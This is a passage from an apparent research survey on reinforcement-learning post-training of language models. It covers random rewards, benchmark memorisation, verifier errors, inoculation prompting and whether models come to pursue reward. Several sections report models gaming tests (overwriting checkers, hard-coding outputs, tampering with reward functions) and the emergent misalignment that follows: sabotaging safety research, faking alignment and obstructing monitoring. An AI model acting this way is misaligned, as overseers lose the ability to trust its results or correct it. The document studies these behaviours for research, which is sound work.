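A prompt can strengthen the habit without training. When the researchers made the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same prompt lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2 models, which had no useful coding habit to strengthen. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

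### Does clipping favour old habits?

Random rewards don't favour code, so something else in the training must, and Shao and colleagues suggested that it is clipping. When rewards are random, clipping tends to pull probabilities back to where they started, because once a token's probability has passed a clipping limit, only updates that move it back still have an effect.

Very probable tokens are an exception. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token that starts at 85%. Clipping at the usual 20% would put its upper limit at 102%, above any possible probability, so only the lower limit has any effect and the token gains probability on balance. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time, which in this case includes writing code.

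To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. None gave a reliable improvement, and code didn't become steadily more common. However, the runs without clipping were unstable, and some reached high scores by chance. The researchers first left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, using the same model and similar settings. In their repeated runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of an update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

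This calculation isn't decisive, because random pushes partly cancel over many updates, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. If the random pushes are independent and 17 times as large, the total constant push matches the total random push after about 300 updates, and training runs are often at least that long. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence because they show that improvement doesn't require clipping, though clipping may still make it more likely in some setups.

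The same runs are also evidence against sharpening as a general explanation. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved both with clipping, where entropy fell, and without it, where entropy rose. They show that random rewards can either lower or raise entropy. With two options and no clipping, entropy falls on average if the more probable option has a probability below about 82%, and rises if it is above. Random rewards can therefore make a very confident model less confident.

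### Has the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 models had seen MATH-500 problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model completed any question exactly. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems, and probably their solutions, were in Qwen's training text.

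If the model has memorised the answers, training may only need to help it produce them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that training with spurious rewards makes a model retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

To keep memorized answers out of the test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and held back 300 for testing. Because the answers had many decimal places, the correct reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the right one. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

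This rules out the idea that any reward will improve a model that is good at mathematics. It doesn't prove that memory caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in other ways. For example, a habit of setting up problems in code may help less when the problem is already written as an expression.

Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only returned the model to the accuracy it had without the template.

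### Do strong models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of the training problems. They trained a version of Llama 8B that had learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions, and without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients became so large that training collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve in the same way. When trained on harder problems from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated in accuracy, while the Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ improved early on.

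These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models. They are weaker evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues report that the original Llama model and its teacher both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

Their theory compares random rewards with perfect ones. For a group of G responses with c correct ones, it measures how much total advantage the correct responses lose on average when coin flips replace the true rewards:

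average loss = c × (G − c) / G

In a group of 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct, 3 when twelve are correct, and 1.75 when fourteen are correct. The loss is therefore smaller for strong models, and their accuracy should fluctuate less during training.

But the formula doesn't explain why they improve. c × (G − c) / G is also the total advantage that correct responses would get from perfect rewards, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever the pass rate. The formula is symmetric, so a group of 16 loses as little with two correct responses as with fourteen. A small loss means the random rewards disturb the model less, and any improvement must have another cause.

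### Two checkpoints, the same responses

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the difference lies in the responses or in the model that learns from them. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. One came from the end of its main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after the model had trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text in a stage called mid-training.

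Each checkpoint produced a set of responses to newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the models couldn't have memorised. The researchers assigned the rewards at random, then trained both checkpoints on each set for 500 updates, using the same responses and rewards for both. They ran each combination of checkpoint and set 16 times.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
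|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the responses and rewards can't fully explain the outcome. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference either, because it depends on how many responses in a group are correct, and both checkpoints trained on the same responses.

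Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, such as the one that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run gained 66.5 points, while all 16 runs in its row gained about 72 in total. The other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points each on average, so the comparison of 4.5 with 0.6 depends almost entirely on one lucky run. The comparison of 13.7 with 2.9 is more reliable, because the later checkpoint's mean gain on its own responses would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

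Mao and colleagues prove that rewards drawn independently of the responses carry no information about which responses are correct. The proof covers the whole procedure only if nobody uses the correct answers to decide when to stop or which run to keep. Picking the 80% run out of 16 requires looking at those answers, so the mean is the better measure of what random rewards achieve.

When the checkpoints trained on their own fresh responses, the results varied even more. The later checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, because four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, though, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points on average. Correct rewards were much more effective, raising the score of the checkpoint from the end of pretraining by an average of 79.5 points,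 compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

### What reachability explains

Mao and colleagues measure what they call reachability, the best average performance that training can bring out of a checkpoint under limits on the method, the information supplied and the amount of training. Two models with the same current accuracy can differ in reachability. For example, two OLMo checkpoints started at 3.5% on arithmetic, but with correct rewards one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

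Reachability is an incomplete explanation. Saying that a model improved because better performance was within its reach mostly restates the result. One of the experiments gives a clue about what changes. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint that scored 20.5% and replaced the questions in its training prompts with random tokens. In half of the runs, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, while in the other half they made the whole prompt random.

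With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5% accuracy. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The nonsense questions had no answers to learn, so the successful runs must have changed something more general, such as how the model sets out its reasoning or presents its answer. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be this shallow.

A change in one general habit could also explain why random rewards help some models on average. Suppose a model uses a good method 10% of the time, and solves 80% of problems with it but only 5% without it. Its accuracy is 12.5%. Now suppose random updates are equally likely to raise or lower the good method's logit by 3 relative to the alternative. The model ends up using the good method either 69% of the time or less than 1%, so its accuracy becomes about 57% or 5%. The average rises to 31% because the possible gain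 of about 44 points is much larger than the possible loss of about 7.

By the same calculation, pure noise would instead make an already common habit rarer on average. If a model uses the good method 65% of the time, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with code, the same two shifts take it to 97% or 8%, which average 53%. Noise could explain the scattered successes of the OLMo-2 checkpoints, but the repeated gains that Shao and colleagues report require a mechanism that favours common behaviour. Clipping is one candidate, and the way responses share parameters may be another.

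No single explanation fits all of the experiments. Random rewards can improve a model without clipping, memorisation can't explain gains on newly generated problems, and a strong starting model doesn't by itself explain why the updates move it in a useful direction. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also regard the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

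### Controls for a claim that a reward works

If a model improves after training on a new kind of reward, the improvement may not be due to that reward. The most direct control is to train the same model in the same way with random rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with rewards assigned by coin flip. With GRPO, a constant reward can't serve as this control. A reward for format alone is also a useful control, because it shows how much the model gains just by presenting its answers properly.

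The starting model should also be tested fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step. For Qwen models, the comparison should include prompts with and without the chat template. If the trained model only matches the untrained model's best result, training has added little beyond what prompting could achieve.

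Researchers should also use problems written after the model's pretraining data was collected, or generate new ones, and check whether the model can complete test questions from their opening words. They should test more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 model-training studies they surveyed used a Qwen model. Several experiments described earlier relied on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH, including the one that compared training only on correct responses with training only on wrong ones. Their comparisons between methods can still be informative, but a gain on MATH over the untrained model is weak evidence of better reasoning.

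Finally, researchers should run both the new reward and the random one several times and report the mean and spread of final scores for each. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, a researcher who ran the later checkpoint only once on the earlier one's responses would most likely have concluded that random rewards do almost nothing, even though accuracy rose to 80% in the best run.

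## How does an update on one prompt change behaviour on others?

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one prompt can change its responses to all the others. Training relies on this, since a model trained on 50,000 mathematics problems would be of little use if it improved only on those. But mistakes can spread in the same way, and so can behaviours that earn rewards the designers didn't mean to give.

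### The drift formula

Training on one response changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, even if the two answer different prompts. To find the effect of a whole expected update, we average over the training prompts and over the responses the model might give to each. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this result, which for N training prompts and small steps is:

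change in log P(y | x) ≈ step size × (1/N) × Σ Cov(reward(x′, y′), K(y, y′))

The sum runs over all the training prompts x′. The terms mean the following:

- P(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Training doesn't have to sample this response, or even use this prompt.
- y′ is a response that the model might give to the training prompt x′. The covariance weights each y′ by its probability.
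- K(y, y′), which researchers call the tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of log P(y | x) and log P(y′ | x′). It is positive if changing the parameters to favour y′ also favours y, negative if it makes y less probable, and zero if it has no effect on y.
- The covariance is the average of K times the advantage, with the average reward on x′ as the baseline. It is positive if the rewarded responses to x′ have more in common with y than the unrewarded ones do.

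A training prompt therefore has no effect on y if all its responses earn the same reward, or if its good and bad responses resemble y equally. The term for x is the direct effect of training on x. If each prompt had its own parameters, all the other terms would be zero.

Suppose ten training prompts each have a pass rate of 40%, and the model gives the same wrong answer, "13", 5% of the time on every one. For simplicity, let K be 1 between "13" on one prompt and "13" on any other, and 0 for all other pairs. If the verifier mistakenly accepts "13" on a prompt, its advantage there is 0.6, and the prompt contributes 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the sum. If the verifier rejects it, the advantage is −0.4 and the contribution is −0.02. If the verifier accepts "13" on two of the ten prompts, the total is −0.10, so "13" becomes rarer even on those two. If it accepts "13" on four, the total is zero, and if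 it accepts "13" on all ten, the total is 0.30.

In this example, the wrong answer "13" spreads if the share of prompts on which it is accepted is larger than the pass rate. This threshold rises as the pass rate does, so training can strengthen a mistake at first and suppress it later. At a pass rate of 80%, "13" would have to be accepted on more than eight of the ten prompts to spread.

The effect also depends on which prompts the model makes the mistake on. If it answers "13" 20% of the time on the two prompts that accept it and 1% of the time on the other eight, the total at a pass rate of 40% is about 0.21. The wrong answer then becomes more common, even though only a fifth of the prompts accept it, because the model rarely gives it where it would be penalised.

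In real language models, the gradients for different prompts have a lot in common. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer uses them to compute the logit of every possible next token. Tomihari (2026) compared the features for different prompts and responses in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. On a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the average similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

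Tomihari separates the kernel into a part that depends only on this similarity and a part that comes from changes to the features. If no two sets of features point in opposing directions, then under the first part alone, reinforcing a token in one context raises its log-probability more than any other token's in every context. The model therefore needs the second part to learn that a token is right in one context and wrong in another.

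How much an update affects other responses depends on their meaning as well as their wording. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) made one DPO update on a single pair of responses. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed.

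### Planting errors in a multiplication test

Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing parameters in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing one of the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99". On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. The total number of accepted mistakes stayed the same, so the verifiers would look equally good if judged only by their number of errors.

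Before reinforcement learning, supervised training brought the model to 44% accuracy and taught it to occasionally give the wrong answers that earn reward. Averaged over the problems, these wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability on rewarded answers. The KL-regularised optimum would keep this share exactly, because it preserves the odds between responses with equal rewards. But Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, as many developers do.

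When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem and penalised on the other 63, the share had dropped to 0.025 after 400 updates, and accuracy was 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share had risen to 0.160 after 400 updates, and accuracy was 84.0%. These figures are averages over ten runs.

To check that shared parameters caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, all starting from the same parameters. The outcome no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same mistake. Even when all 64 accepted it, the share fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9%.

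The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is weak evidence that sharing makes a common error grow. The ten runs ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median was 0.11, which is below the starting share. Without the highest run, the mean would also be about 0.11. The result becomes much clearer with larger steps, as the average changes in the share show:

| Learning rate | Each wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
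|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The main result used the smallest learning rate that earned nearly the maximum reward, which was 0.001 in most runs. At 0.003, the common error grew in all ten runs. At 0.01, even errors accepted on a single problem grew, and accuracy in that case fell to 27.5%. The learning rate therefore determines whether a given error grows or shrinks, but at every learning rate where training was stable, errors accepted on all the problems ended up with a larger share than those accepted on one. Sampled GRPO with groups of eight gave the same ordering. So did plain gradient steps, though with them the common error took over completely and accuracy fell to zero.

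In another version, Li and colleagues made one wrong answer about equally likely on every problem before reinforcement learning began. Training suppressed that answer even when it counted as correct on half of the problems. This fits the threshold in the example, because the pass rate soon rose above one half.

The threshold is only a rough guide. It accounts only for how training on a wrong answer to one problem affects the same wrong answer on other problems, and ignores, for instance, the effect of learning the correct answers. Li and colleagues calculated this part of the cross-problem effect from the measured gradients, and it had the same sign as the full effect for 70% of the problems they examined. The parts that the threshold ignores were about as large as the part it includes.

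When each error was accepted on one problem, training with a strong KL penalty kept the share of wrong answers at its starting value, whereas training without the penalty nearly eliminated them. Accuracy was 82.1% with the penalty and 97.8% without it.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a verifier that accepted both kinds of error. One repair stopped it from accepting the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, and the other stopped it from accepting a different wrong answer on each problem. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the average gap was 38 points. Models with separate parameters for each problem also had a gap of about 6 points, so sharing parameters clearly mattered only at the higher rate. Even so, a developer with time to fix only some of a verifier's errors should probably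 start with the wrong answers that the model gives on many prompts.

### Verifier errors on real tasks

Random verifier errors are less dangerous than errors a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi show why with a short calculation. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts a fraction a of wrong responses and rejects a fraction b of correct ones. The average reward is a for a wrong response and 1 − b for a correct one, so the difference is 1 − a − b. Subtracting the baseline leaves only this difference. If a is 10% and b is 20%, the average update before any normalisation is 70% as large as with a perfect verifier and points in the same direction.

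In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, so the calculation isn't reliable for every model.

The outcome is often much worse when a feature of the response reliably earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier but only 0.6% when "python" triggered a reward. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. In another team's experiment with a language model as the judge, 94% of responses became the phrase "Thought Process:". Such triggers can earn a reward on any prompt, like the wrong answer that was rewarded on all 64 multiplication problems, so few prompts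 produce updates that discourage them.

Ordinary programming tests produce a different kind of error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 basic Python problems. The reward came from the original tests (about three per problem) in one version and from a separate set of about 105 tests per problem in the other. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and kept everything else the same.

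The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak ones. The upper confidence limit on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set before the experiment as the largest negligible difference.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests. About 48% had real bugs that the weak tests had missed. But rewards for buggy programs were no more common late in training than at the start, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. These rewards didn't become more common in two other small models either. Training apparently selected some existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weak tests. Results might differ for larger models or longer runs.

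Li and colleagues suggest that sharing across prompts could explain why studies of verifier errors disagree. A bug that passes the tests for one problem usually fails on others, while a trick such as editing the test file works on all of them. This is plausible, but nobody has measured in those studies how much of a model's probability of making an error falls on prompts that reward it. Zhang's results also don't quite match the multiplication experiment, since the bugs persisted at a steady rate instead of becoming rarer.

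Even a trick that works on every prompt does no harm until the model finds it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solved number puzzles and could overwrite the program that checked their answers. Gupta and Joshi found that hacking took hold in only two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone, although it reached 80% to 90% of responses at its peak.

### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

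A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also become deceptive or harmful in situations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from training on a narrow task emergent misalignment. They first found it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known case from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which Jose and Stastny summarise in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). The Anthropic team trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Once the models had learned to exploit the tests, they also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a later post on the same question, lists three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, adding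 varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

Outside researchers don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so they have built their own versions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one setting, the prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the same tricks.

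With the tricks in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. With the documents alone, both Olmo models did and both GPT-OSS models didn't. The researchers then gave the models unrelated tests. In one, the model could frame a colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it could obstruct a new system for monitoring AI. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour in some of the worst runs:

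| Model | Learned the tricks from | Average over all tests | Frames a colleague | Obstructs monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B | documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

Most of the increase in misalignment came from one or two evaluations, and the models seldom gave misaligned answers to general questions. Some comparison runs also became slightly more misaligned, even though their tasks had no exploitable tests. Golechha and colleagues therefore describe the hacking as consistent and the misalignment as inconsistent. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports a similar outcome.

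Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. After 24 GRPO updates, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Their misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, rose at about the same point in training as their rate of cheating. The scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

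The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Jose and Stastny's measures included broad ratings such as whether the model did something "disappointing". Golechha and colleagues counted only clearly malicious, power-seeking or deceptive behaviour, after finding that earlier graders had mistaken small models' confused answers for misalignment. The studies also used different models and training tasks, and any of these differences could explain why one effect looks stronger.

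Under the drift formula, reinforcing cheating on tests will also strengthen other dishonest behaviour if the same parameter changes favour both. Neither study measured those gradients, but Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's existing associations affect what spreads. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents in which reward hackers judged ethical questions by their consequences. When this model later learned to cheat on programming tasks, it appealed to consequences much more often. The original model didn't change in this way when it learned to cheat.

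Breaking an existing association was harder. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. A model trained on them spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five. A model's statements about a behaviour therefore seem to be a poor guide to how learning that behaviour will change it. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it.

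### Inoculation prompting

A simple change to the training prompt can have more effect than all those documents. In another set of runs, Jose and Stastny told the model during reinforcement learning that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

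Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in supervised fine-tuning (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). They took training examples that showed an unwanted behaviour and added an instruction asking for it, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They left the responses unchanged and removed the instruction after training.

In one experiment, Qwen-2-7B was trained entirely on programs that hard-coded the expected output of a test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model became better at writing correct programs than before training, because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Inoculation prompting also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant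 reviews.

The instruction may help partly because it leaves the model less to learn. In the table model from earlier sections, imitating a response raises its logit by the step size times 1 − p, where p is the response's probability. If the model cheats 2% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 1 − p is 0.98, but it falls to 0.10 if the instruction makes the model cheat 90% of the time. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings.

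But this can't be the whole explanation. None of the inoculation prompts made the untrained Qwen model cheat, yet some still protected it. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns the behaviour thoroughly. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the unusual instruction, which it won't meet in normal use. In terms of the drift formula, cheating with permission may have less in common with misbehaviour under ordinary prompts than cheating without permission does.

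If the behaviour depends on context, it may return in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Such inoculation reduces misalignment in standard tests, but the models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. The method is also sensitive to wording. In the flattery experiment, Wichers and colleagues found that the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond".

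Results in reinforcement learning are also mixed. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with each of six prompts, and the inoculation prompts produced the most misalignment on two of the tests. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each prompt only once and used a KL penalty. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites findings that training with any fixed prompt provides part of the benefit, and that sentences resembling the inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even if they mean the opposite.

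One proposed remedy is to include a password in the inoculation prompt and block that password when the model is in use. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe using basic inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Inoculation adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompt. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) instead removed such a request from the prompt before training, and the model cheated more even though every answer it trained on was honest.

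The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to treat particular inputs as special cases. With this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and kept only the honest solutions, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these without the system prompt.

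On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more than the original model. It cheated nearly as much as a model trained only on cheating solutions with the original system prompt kept. Training on the honest solutions with that system prompt kept reduced cheating.

The cause seems to be the reasoning that came before the answers. This is a credit-assignment problem, because the filter judged the final program correctly but did not check the reasoning, and training reinforced both. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a special case to satisfy a wrong test, then wrote a correct program. Fine-tuning made such reasoning more common with an ordinary prompt, and on other problems the reasoning led to cheating.

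Readers questioned whether all the examples were honest. The researchers had used a language model to detect cheating, but they also inspected many examples by hand and removed two or three it had missed. They had seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, which didn't need a model to detect cheating.

Another objection is that training on cheating solutions kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, which may have acted as an inoculation and made the result look less harmful. When the researchers removed the prompt from this training too, it increased cheating the most.

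The effect also depends on how much a model cheats to begin with. After training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, GPT-4o cheated more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training, cheated less. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more cheating than keeping it.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on selected responses, which is closer to rejection sampling than to GRPO, and the researchers don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect requires visible reasoning. One commenter pointed out that reinforcing written reasoning is different from reinforcing the internal computation that produced an answer. Training on the honest programs without the reasoning would help to separate the two, but the researchers hadn't run that test.

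## Does a model trained on reward come to pursue reward?

A model that learns to overwrite its tests earns more reward, but it doesn't follow that the model wants reward. It may have picked up a habit, or it may simply treat passing the tests as the task. People who argue about whether training makes models pursue reward often have different claims in mind:

- Training selects for behaviour that scored well.
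- The trained model games its task specification, for example by writing the expected outputs into a program instead of computing them.
- The model chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, and would act differently if it expected the grader to reward something else.

The update formula supports only the claim about selection, and only on average and for small steps. Reward only scales the update, which comes after the model finishes its response, so the model need never receive the reward as input. The four-response model used earlier is just four logits, which can't represent a reward or a grader, yet training still raises its pass rate.

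The update formula doesn't rule out a model that pursues reward. An update strengthens the computations that produced a high-scoring response, and in a large model these could include predicting what the grader will score highly.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of models trained with methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Several prominent writers on AI risk had assumed that a capable enough model would try to maximise its reward signal, if necessary by seizing control of it.

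In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing the trash, the bin and its own movements, so the update strengthens computations about those things. The robot may later work out that the button causes its updates, but no update has yet strengthened a wish to press it. A robot that cares about clearing trash even has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to care about the button instead.

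Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. A robot that seeks red objects then scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim in life.

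Convergence proofs like those discussed earlier don't settle the question either. They show which actions a policy ends up taking if it keeps sampling every action, but a robot that never presses the button gets no update for pressing it.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates Turner's claim more narrowly: a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise the reward function. This version is hard to dispute. A comment on the post lists several stronger readings. They differ on whether the claim is about the reward function or the number stored in the computer's memory, about a model's explicit goals or only its behaviour, and about current models or models of any size.

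### What pretraining changes

In 2025 Turner withdrew one of the original arguments, which held that reward could become a model's main goal only if the model thought about reward early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward is. Turner acknowledged that this doesn't apply to language models, because they learn about graders and reward hacking from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons that the grader probably checks edge cases, and its response then scores well, the training update reinforces that reasoning too. Turner also thinks models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs chase reward, and may act out that stereotype.

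Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has set out what would count as one:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, the model takes the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied situations.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward and no training on examples of doing so.
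- The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Hard-coding test outputs doesn't qualify, because it is only an unintended way to complete the task. The last condition is so strict that a model could pursue only its grader's approval and still not qualify, if it never had a chance to interfere with the signal.

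Turner cites as evidence a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A model with a strong, general desire for higher reward would surely have done it more often. But the rate could also be low because Claude rarely thought of the idea, or because it considered the idea wrong.

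A low rate of tampering is also less reassuring if training continues. At one in 4,100, another 100,000 responses would include about 24 cases, and if tampering earned the maximum reward, the updates would reinforce it. Turner points out that the experiment tested only tampering. A model can also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and Turner knew of no experimental data on that.

### A planner inside a simple policy

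Critics object that a simple training rule can select a policy that does aim at reward. Suppose a network pulls one of two levers 20 times per round. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, with the levers assigned at random before each round. A network that doesn't receive the rewards as input averages 10 per round. A network that receives each reward as input can learn to stay with a lever that gives a reward and switch after a failure, which averages 19.5.

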